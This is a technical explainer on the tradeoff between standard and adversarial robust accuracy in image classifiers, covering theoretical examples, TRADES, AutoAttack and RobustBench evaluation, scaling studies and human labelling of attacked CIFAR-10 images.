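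With equal variances, the optimal boundary stays in the same place as the budget ε grows, then disappears. For N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), the robust risk of the threshold at 0 exceeds 1/2 once ε is above 1, and Pydi and Jog point out that the optimal classifier suddenly becomes constant. Between ε = 0.99 and ε = 1.01, the lowest robust risk rises only from 49.6% to 50%, but the standard risk of the classifier that achieves it jumps from 15.9% to 50%. A designer who minimises robust risk alone could give up a useful classifier to reduce robust risk by less than half a percentage point.

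When the variances are unequal, any positive perturbation budget moves the optimal boundary. Suppose the narrow class is N(0, 1) and the wide class is N(0, 4), with standard deviation 2. The Bayes classifier assigns inputs within 1.36 of zero to the narrow class and has a standard risk of 33.9%. At ε = 0.5, the optimal robust classifier extends that region to 2.35. Its standard risk is 38.9% and its robust risk is 45.5%. The Bayes classifier has a robust risk of 51.9%, worse than guessing. The optimal boundary keeps moving outwards as ε grows, but the classifier never becomes exactly constant.

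The uniform case shows why the region assigned to the narrow class expands. Let one class be uniform on [4, 6] and the other on [0, 10]. The Bayes classifier assigns [4, 6] to the narrow class and has a standard risk of 10%. At ε = 0.5, the adversary can push half of the narrow class out of that interval, and the robust risk is 40%. Extending the interval by ε on both sides, to [3.5, 6.5], protects the whole narrow class. The resulting classifier has the lowest possible robust risk, 20%, but its standard risk is 15%.

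In more than one dimension, the curvature of the boundary matters as well. Where the boundary bends, the curve at distance ε is longer on one side than on the other, so the longer side contains more vulnerable inputs for the same density. Morris and colleagues use this balance to explain their result that the optimal robust region lies within a distance of order ε of the Bayes region if the Bayes boundary is smooth. They consider the point of the robust region that lies farthest outside the Bayes region. The robust boundary can't bend inwards much there, or a neighbouring point would lie farther out, so the two densities must be equal up to a difference of order ε. Since the difference between the densities grows at a definite rate with distance from the Bayes boundary, the point must lie within a constant times ε of that boundary. For irregular boundaries, a different argument, which removes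 a ball from the region and compares the risks, gives a distance of order √ε.

An earlier bound by two of the three researchers, ε^(1/(d+2)), was useless in high dimensions. For d = 784 and ε = 0.001, it equals 0.99. The exponent in the new bounds doesn't depend on d, but the constant can grow in proportion to d. That growth is how the boundary in the 100-coordinate example can rotate by 10 degrees at a budget of 0.05. Morris and colleagues call the distance between the two regions "geometric accuracy", which is a different quantity from standard risk.

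### Unequal class frequencies

All the examples so far have equally common classes. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives optimal robust classifiers for two and three normally distributed classes of any frequency, under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. It finds that the conflict between standard and robust accuracy grows as the data become more imbalanced. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) proves that, for two normal classes with the same covariance and an ℓ∞ budget, a linear classifier remains optimal among all classifiers when the frequencies differ.

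Suppose the classes are again N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), but the class at 1 makes up 90% of the data. The Bayes threshold moves from 0 to −1.10, because an input must look much more like the rare class than the common one before the rare label becomes more probable. An adversary who can shift each input by up to 0.5 effectively moves the means to −0.5 and 0.5. The inputs then carry less information about the label, so the class frequencies matter more and the optimal robust threshold moves to −2.20.

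| Threshold, at ε = 0.5 | Standard risk | Robust risk | Unperturbed rare inputs misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.10 (Bayes) | 7.0% | 12.2% | 54% |
| −2.20 (optimal robust) | 8.9% | 9.9% | 88% |
| None (always the common class) | 10.0% | 10.0% | 100% |

At this budget, minimising robust risk raises standard risk by 1.9 percentage points here, compared with zero when the classes are equally frequent. The added errors fall on the rare class, which the average doesn't show. The optimal robust classifier makes almost no errors on the common class but misclassifies most of the rare one. If the rare class matters more, as when it is a disease, minimising robust risk could be a poor choice.

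### The price of a limit on standard risk

A compromise between the two extremes is to limit the excess standard risk (the standard risk minus the Bayes risk) and find the lowest robust risk within that limit. Zhang, Peng and Yang calculated how this minimum depends on the limit for the worst distribution with a given smoothness β and margin exponent α, which describe how the label probabilities behave near the Bayes boundary.

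The calculation extends the earlier one, in which a classifier either ignores or follows each switch in the more likely label. If excess standard risk is limited to s, the classifier can ignore switches on intervals up to a length of about h = s^(1/(β(1+α))). The worst distribution has about h^(αβ−1) intervals of that length, so following their switches adds about ε · h^(αβ−1) to the robust risk.

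For α = ½ and β = 1, the added risk is ε/s^(1/3). The next table gives the excess robust risk, also measured from the Bayes risk, for ε = 0.001, unlimited data and all constants set to 1.

| Limit on excess standard risk | Lowest excess robust risk |
|---|---|
| 0.00003 or less | 0.032 |
| 0.0001 | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.0056 or more | 0.0056 |

The curve is flat at both ends. Below 0.00003, the ignored intervals are shorter than ε, and a stricter limit on excess standard risk does not increase robust risk because the adversary can already reach every input near a switch. Above 0.0056, the classifier already ignores every switch worth ignoring. Between these limits, accepting an excess standard risk of 0.001 cuts the excess robust risk by about two thirds.

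Zhang, Peng and Yang found the same shape in a simulation with 3,000 training points. Their theorem also implies that, with a limited sample, a classifier can't always learn at the best possible rate for both standard and robust risk. For α = ½, β = 1, one dimension and a perturbation budget of n^(−1/2), achieving the best rate for standard risk leaves an excess robust risk of order n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−3/8). This conflict is mild, since the two rates differ by a factor of n^(1/24), which is only 1.8 for a million examples.

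### Why robust training loses accuracy in practice

Adversarially trained networks usually have a higher standard error than ordinary ones. In 2018 experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images was 92.2% after ordinary training and 79.6% after adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Researchers have attributed this loss of accuracy to the data distribution, the choice of model, the amount of data and the training method.

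Tsipras and colleagues suggest that real images resemble their constructed distribution, with a few reliable features and many brittle ones. If so, the loss of standard accuracy is permanent. The main objection is that the classes in image benchmarks seem too far apart. In the samples of cats and dogs that Pydi and Jog examined, no two images of different classes were close enough to force an error, even at several times the usual perturbation budget. Tsipras and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, the best networks may owe their accuracy to brittle features, which robust training takes away. This is plausible, but it attributes the loss to what networks learn and gives up the claim that the distribution makes it unavoidable.

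**The model class.** Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, proposed that the model may be too simple to be accurate and robust at once. As Morris and colleagues report, he found a classification problem for which every linear classifier satisfies

R_ε(f) + R_0(f)^γ ≥ 1 for some γ > 0,

so the two risks can't both be small. If γ were ½, for instance, a standard risk of 1% would force a robust risk of at least 90%.

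An example with three points in the plane shows how lowering robust risk can reduce standard accuracy. Class −1 has points at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), class +1 has a point at (0, 0.1), all three are equally likely, and the ℓ2 budget is 0.5. A straight line can separate the classes, but it must pass through the gap of 0.1 below the middle point. This puts it within 0.2 of all three points, so its robust risk is 1. The lowest robust risk a linear classifier can achieve is 1/3, by misclassifying one point, which makes its standard risk 1/3 as well. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest point has zero standard and robust risk, because points of different classes are at least 2 apart.

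More flexible models would remove this type of accuracy loss, and the bounds of Morris and colleagues support that view for small perturbation budgets. But flexibility can't remove every accuracy loss, because the inequality with δ and p from Tsipras and colleagues holds for any classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe the result as being about linear classifiers.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) showed that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. According to Tsipras and colleagues, the number of examples grows by a factor polynomial in the dimension, and the conflict between robustness and accuracy disappears in that setting with unlimited data.

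Suppose the classes are normally distributed with 10,000 coordinates, each with mean y and standard deviation 5, and the adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. A simple learning rule uses the average of y·x over the training examples as its weights. With one example, the standard risk is about 0.004%, but the robust risk is almost 100%. The robust risk falls to about 70% with four examples, about 1% with nine and practically zero with 25. The random errors in the weights mostly cancel on unperturbed inputs, but the adversary can exploit every one of them. If the means were known exactly, the same equal-weight classifier would be optimal for both risks.

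Morris and colleagues mention that Raghunathan and colleagues also studied the conflict with limited data. Morris and colleagues' own theorem shows that about ε^(−3d) examples are enough to guarantee that a classifier optimal for the sample lies close to the Bayes region. For ε = 0.1 and only ten dimensions, that is 10^30 examples. Far fewer may be enough, but no image dataset is close to that size.

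Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy on MNIST when the training set was small and reduced it when the training set was large. This seems to be evidence against a shortage of data as the whole explanation, because the loss of accuracy should then shrink as the dataset grows. However, their largest samples were the full benchmark training sets, so the result doesn't rule out a recovery with far more data.

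Yang and colleagues argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that if classes are more than 2ε apart, an accurate and robust classifier exists, so any loss of accuracy must come from training methods that fail to find it. The concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues are a clear example of this failure, since a single threshold on the radius would be perfect but the trained networks remained vulnerable.

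But a good classifier can exist without anyone being able to learn it from the available examples. The earlier example of random points with random labels is also perfectly separated, and no method could learn anything from it. Separation in a sample therefore makes it less likely that the distribution causes the loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show that the training method does.

Under these explanations, a loss of accuracy caused by the model should shrink with larger networks, one caused by a lack of data should shrink with more examples, and one caused by the distribution should remain despite both. For photographs at a budget of 8/255, the distribution is the least supported explanation, given the distances between the classes. The other three are harder to tell apart, because a larger network usually also needs more data and a different training method, and all three could well be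 true at once.

### How TRADES weighs the two risks

TRADES, the method that Zhang, Xing and colleagues built on the split between standard and boundary risk, lets the user choose how much standard accuracy to give up. It minimises

E[ L(p(x), y) + b · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D( p(x), p(x + δ) ) ],

where p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the labels. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the unperturbed input. In the second, D measures how far the probabilities at x + δ differ from those at x, normally by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The weight b sets the exchange rate between the two.

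The true label appears only in the first term, so the second term penalises any change in the prediction, even when the original prediction was wrong. With the 0-1 loss in place of the smooth losses, the objective would be R_0(f) + b · T_ε(f), where T_ε(f) is the probability that the prediction changes somewhere in the ball around an input. For b = 1, this sum is an upper bound on robust risk, because T_ε(f) is at least as large as the boundary risk.

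The 100-coordinate example illustrates the effect of the weight. At a budget of 0.15, T_ε is 31.7% for the Bayes classifier, 7.3% for the classifier that uses only the first coordinate, and zero for a constant classifier.

| Classifier | b = 0.25 | b = 1 | b = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | **0.12** | 0.35 | 1.94 |
| First coordinate only | 0.18 | **0.23** | 0.59 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** |

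The lowest value in each column is in bold. It belongs to the Bayes classifier when the weight is small, to the robust classifier when the weight is moderate, and to a classifier that ignores its input when the weight is large. The weights used in practice apply to smooth losses on a different scale, so these numbers don't apply there, but too large a weight is harmful for the same reason.

Other training methods in effect give the boundary risk a fixed weight. Min-max training with the 0-1 loss minimises R_0 + R_bdy. Training on half unperturbed and half attacked inputs minimises the average of standard and robust risk, which is R_0 + ½R_bdy. When Tsipras and colleagues tried this mixture on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, standard accuracy rose from 79.6% to 84.7% and robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%, roughly as expected from a lower weight.

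An adjustable weight does not guarantee a better classifier. Zhang, Peng and Yang compared several methods for classifying 569 breast tumours as benign or malignant from three measurements. In their own method, they smooth the estimated label probabilities and choose the amount of smoothing by its error under attack. Averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.08, the test error was 7.0% for TRADES, 6.8% for min-max training and 6.4% for their method. The difference between TRADES and min-max training is about as large as the standard error of either figure.

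## Measuring the gap on trained classifiers

The robust risks in the earlier examples are exact because the classifiers are linear or the data are very simple. For a large network, counting mistakes on a test set gives an estimate of standard risk, but nobody can compute robust risk exactly, even for the images in that set. Researchers bound it from below with attacks and, less often, from above with certificates.

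### Why the worst case is out of reach

For a linear classifier, the dual norm gives the worst case in one calculation. Networks have no such formula, and a perturbation ball contains too many images to test them all.

Many units in a typical network output max(z, 0), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs, so each outputs either zero or z. Once we fix which units output zero, the network's scores are linear in the input, and finding the worst perturbation is easy. But if n units can switch between zero and z within the ball, there may be as many as 2^n patterns to check. For n = 300 this is about 10^90, and large networks have far more units. Exact methods can rule out many patterns at once, but their running time can still grow exponentially with n.

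An attack such as projected gradient descent follows the gradient towards a point with a high loss. If the network mislabels that point, the error is certain, because anyone can check the label and confirm that the point is in the ball. If the attack fails, the ball may still contain an error, since the loss can have many local peaks and the attack may have stopped at one that the network labels correctly.

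A certificate is a proof that the network gives the correct label throughout the ball. One simple method replaces each number the network computes with an interval that contains all its possible values. Suppose a network takes a single input x and outputs the score max(x, 0) − max(x − 0.4, 0), where a positive score is correct. If x = 1 and the perturbation budget is 0.5, the first term lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second between 0.1 and 1.1. Subtracting the intervals gives a score between −0.6 and 1.4, so the method can't certify the input. Yet the score is 0.4 everywhere in the ball, because both terms change by the same amount. Like a failed attack, a missing certificate therefore leaves open whether the ball contains an error.

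### Bounds from 1,000 test images

Suppose a network misclassifies 60 of 1,000 unperturbed test images. Attacks cause errors on another 300, and a certification method proves that 450 are safe.

| Result | Images | Robust error? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without perturbation | 60 | Yes |
| Correct, but an attack succeeds | 300 | Yes |
| Correct and certified | 450 | No |
| Correct, no successful attack and no certificate | 190 | Unknown |

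At least 360 of the 1,000 images count as robust errors, and at most 1,000 − 450 = 550 do, so the robust risk on this sample is between 36% and 55%. The standard risk is 6%, so the classifier's gap is between 30 and 49 percentage points.

These figures describe a sample of 1,000 images rather than the whole distribution. The standard error of a proportion q from n independent images is √(q(1 − q)/n), which is 1.5 percentage points for the lower bound and 1.6 for the upper one. Moving each bound outwards by 1.96 standard errors gives a range of 33% to 58%, which contains the true robust risk with about 95% confidence. With 10,000 images and the same proportions, the range would still be 35% to 56%. More test images reduce the sampling error, but only better attacks or certificates can resolve the 190 unknown cases.

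Certificates can leave little uncertainty about a network's robust risk if the network is designed for them. A 2024 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard on the website of Carlini, a security researcher, lists a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with 32.64% accuracy under attack and 32.24% certified accuracy, both for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its robust risk on the test set is therefore between 67.4% and 67.8%. Its standard risk is 55.3%, and the gap of about 12 points is small partly because the network misclassifies so many unperturbed images.

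For the most accurate robust networks, published figures usually come from attacks alone. "Robust accuracy" then means the share of images on which every attack failed, so 1 minus this share is only a lower bound on robust risk, and the gap calculated from it is also a lower bound. If one network has a lower error under attack than another, its true robust risk is probably lower too, but attacks can't prove that.

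### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Until about 2020, researchers who proposed a defence normally chose the attacks that tested it. They could easily overestimate robustness, even in good faith, because a badly tuned attack finds fewer errors. Gradient masking also made some defences look more robust than they were.

Croce and Hein proposed a standard test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks and counts an image as a robust error if any of them succeeds:

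- Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that doesn't change when all the network's scores are multiplied by a constant, so a network can't weaken the attack merely by producing very large scores.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack tries random changes to square patches of the image and needs no gradients.

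Croce and Hein tested published defences against AutoAttack and found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in 48 of 49 cases. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight. Carlini's copy of the leaderboard includes four defences from 2019 and 2020 with a robust accuracy below 2%. By contrast, it lists the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues at 44.0%, close to the 45.8% they measured with their own attacks.

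*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned the test into a public leaderboard. It accepts only networks that generally have nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and don't run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

A defence can be unusually resistant to those four attacks, so RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, and AutoAttack displays a warning when its result may be unreliable. One defence that triggered this warning had an accuracy of 71.28% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy fell to 64.20% on perturbations computed for the network it modifies and then applied to the defence. For another defence, more random restarts of Square Attack and one extra gradient attack reduced the accuracy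 from 18.5% to 7.4%.

A small demonstration in the documentation by Croce and colleagues shows how a stronger attack raises the lower bound on robust risk. A network from 2019 classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 58% under ordinary projected gradient descent, 54% under AutoAttack's cross-entropy version, and 52% after adding a second version with a different loss. The bound therefore rose from 42% to 48%. On the full test set of 10,000 images, AutoAttack gives a bound of 40.5% for the same network. Most of this 7.5-point difference is probably due to chance, since the sampling standard error with 50 images is about 7 points.

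Researchers are still tempted to use fewer images or attacks because a full evaluation takes a lot of compute. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the CIFAR test images and a reduced set of attacks, and reports accuracies about 0.5 points above those on RobustBench. That difference is too small to matter for most purposes, but it is larger than the difference between some neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

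*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) makes a different criticism, that simple detectors recognise almost all images perturbed by AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. This matters for a system that can reject suspicious inputs, but R_ε assumes the classifier must label every input.

### Current accuracies

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The robust networks include all 98 on RobustBench's list for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which were published between 2018 and 2024. A chart caption gives the robust accuracy of these 98 as 27–64%, but this range must be a mistake, because the text reports 75.28% for the most robust one.

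Even 75.28% is probably too high. A May 2026 copy of the tables that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software gives 73.10% for the same network. Bunzel used the accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas RobustBench is meant to list the lowest accuracy under any known attack, which would explain the difference. The lower figure is the better estimate because it includes errors that AutoAttack missed.

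By that standard, the best CIFAR-10 network in the tables comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It is a WideResNet, a convolutional network with many channels in each layer. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first in June 2026.

The RobustBench tables don't include some newer results. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues report higher accuracies for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. The researchers ran AutoAttack themselves. The next table compares their results with the best in the RobustBench tables. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

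| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Standard risk | Robust risk, at least | Gap in points, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 6.3% | 26.3% | 20.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Transformer, Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% | 4.2% | 25.0% | 20.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet, RobustBench | 95.54% | 84.97% | 4.5% | 15.0% | 10.6 |
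| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | Transformer, Wu and colleagues | 97.00% | 86.06% | 3.0% | 13.9% | 10.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet, RobustBench | 75.22% | 42.66% | 24.8% | 57.3% | 32.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Transformer, Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% | 17.6% | 55.9% | 38.4 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Transformer, RobustBench | 78.62% | 59.68% | 21.4% | 40.3% | 18.9 |

"Clean accuracy" is accuracy on unperturbed images, or 1 minus the standard risk. The rows for different datasets are not directly comparable. ImageNet has the smallest gap of the three ℓ∞ settings, but its budget is half as large. The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is small compared with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 1.74.

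Small differences in rank mean little. Croce and colleagues evaluate ImageNet networks on 5,000 images, so each score has a sampling standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The two best networks score 59.68% and 59.56%, a difference of six images.

Without robust training, the gap is almost as large as it can be. The ordinary WideResNet on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of zero at both budgets. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares many image classifiers and found that AutoAttack reduced accuracy to below 10% for nearly all those without adversarial training. Its main comparison uses weaker attacks because AutoAttack left too little accuracy to tell the models apart.

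Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved fastest before 2021. The network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.0% on the leaderboard, and the best result in a late 2020 version of RobustBench was 65.87%. The best result in the current tables is less than 8 points higher. Clean accuracy has also improved, from 87.1% for the network of Mądry and colleagues to 93.7%, so the gap between clean and robust accuracy has shrunk from 43 points to 20.

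### The cost in standard risk

Nobody knows the Bayes classifier or the optimal robust classifier for photographs, so nobody can calculate exactly how much higher the robust classifier's standard risk is. Bunzel instead measures the difference in clean accuracy between a robust network and an ordinary one, which depends heavily on the choice of ordinary network.

| Setting | Networks | Mean gap of the classifier | Mean cost against the best ordinary network | Mean cost against a similar architecture |
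|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 34.1 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 15.4 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 34.5 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 26.4 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

Differences are in percentage points, and gaps are calculated from mean clean and robust accuracies. The best ordinary network for CIFAR-10 has an accuracy of 99.5%, but it differs from most robust networks in much more than the lack of adversarial training. Comparing similar architectures removes some of these differences, but about half of these comparisons use a related architecture because no accuracy is available for the exact one. Many robust networks also train on millions of extra images, which can hide part of the loss in clean accuracy caused by robust training. One ℓ2-robust network is 0.4 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, but it used extra data,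 so this doesn't show that robust training had no effect on clean accuracy.

The averages also include many old networks. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ have a mean clean accuracy 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary network, about half the average shortfall for the whole list. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues falls 5.8 points short, while the gap between its robust and standard error is 20.0 points. Its clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of the ordinary WideResNet on RobustBench, though again the two differ in size and training data.

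The mean gap is nearly the same on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, about 34 points, but the CIFAR-100 networks are less robust on the images they classify correctly without an attack. Attacks cause errors on 52% of those images, compared with 39% on CIFAR-10. The gaps are still similar because the CIFAR-100 networks classify fewer images correctly without an attack.

A better classifier can even have a larger gap. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, has a clean accuracy of 83.08% and a robust accuracy of 41.80% on CIFAR-100. Compared with the WideResNet in the table of current accuracies, its error rate is 7.9 percentage points lower on unperturbed images and only 0.9 points higher under attack. Most people would prefer MixedNUTS, although its gap is 41.3 points and the WideResNet's is 32.6. These results also suggest that robustness doesn't require much of the accuracy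 loss seen in robust networks on CIFAR-100.

When Wu and colleagues raised the weight in TRADES from 2 to 6 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1% and robust accuracy fell from 71.2% to 70.7%. The gap narrowed from 24.0 to 22.4 points, even though both risks rose.

### Would larger networks close the gap?

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on model size, the amount of training data and its quality. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images from generative models. They then fitted the formula

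L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where L is the loss on the test set, which mixes errors on unperturbed and attacked images, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The terms with N and D shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. B and E also depend on how closely the artificial images resemble real ones.

They converted the loss into accuracy and found that, even with artificial images of perfect quality, robust accuracy levels off near 90%. By the same formula, reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fast processors available in 2024. Their best network took more than 10^21 operations. They also used the formula to find that the previous best network was too large for its training data, and a network with less than a third as many parameters beat it by 0.9 points with the same amount of computation.

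The 90% limit is much less certain than these practical results. It comes from extrapolating over many orders of magnitude, and the constant E describes only WideResNets with one style of training. A better architecture or training method could have a smaller E.

Wu and colleagues found further gains with a different architecture. Their larger transformer reached a robust accuracy of 72.2% after 2,000 passes through the training data and 75.0% after 10,000. They also varied the share of artificial images used to train a smaller transformer:

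| Training images | Standard risk | Robust risk, at least | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10 images only | 22.8% | 43.2% | 20.3 |
| 90% artificial, 10% original | 5.6% | 26.2% | 20.6 |

The artificial images reduced both risks by about 17 points and left the gap almost unchanged. This supports the view that a lack of data causes much of the lost standard accuracy, at least for transformers, which tend to overfit small datasets, but it doesn't explain the remaining gap. The robust risk figures come from projected gradient descent, which usually finds about 1 point fewer errors than AutoAttack.

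*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attack success rate falls with the logarithm of model size. However, its attacks are random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, so this trend may not hold for the worst point in a norm ball.

### How people classify the attacked images

To find out why robust accuracy might level off, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people labelled the attacked versions and then the originals. If they would classify the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on all 10,000 attacked images would be 90.46%. GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, would reach 85.31% under the same assumption.

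The human figure is close to the predicted limit for networks, but the study is small and all three participants belonged to the research team. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the originals of these difficult images, so errors unrelated to the attack probably account for three or four of the 9.5 percentage points of human error.

In another respect, 9.5% is too low as an estimate of human robust risk. AutoAttack optimised the perturbations to fool the network, and an adversary who could optimise against human vision might cause more errors within the same budget. Bartoldson and colleagues make the same point and say their figure shows how often the correct class remains visible in images designed to fool the network.

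They judged 727 of the 2,629 images to be invalid, meaning the original label no longer fitted. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants, including GPT-4, chose the original label, or one person chose it with high confidence. Some invalid images showed no clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class. For example, one attacked photograph of a horse no longer looked like a horse to them.

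The usual assumption that perturbations of up to 8/255 don't change the label therefore fails for about 7% of the test set when the attack targets this network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend removing such images from the benchmark. This would make it a fairer test of vision, but the set of invalid images depends on the network under attack, so different networks could be tested on different images.

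The known lower bounds for CIFAR-10 are far below all of these error rates. The optimal transport bound for cats and dogs is zero even at 40/255, but it covers only two classes and a fixed set of known images. It also assumes that the correct label for an altered cat image is still "cat" even if the image now looks like a dog, so it is compatible with a human error rate near 10%.

Changed labels explain only part of the network's errors. The invalid images account for 7.3 percentage points of its 26.3% robust risk. The other 19.0 points come from images that still counted as valid, and people classified about 83% of those correctly on average. A classifier that matched people on these images would have a much lower robust risk than any network in the tables.
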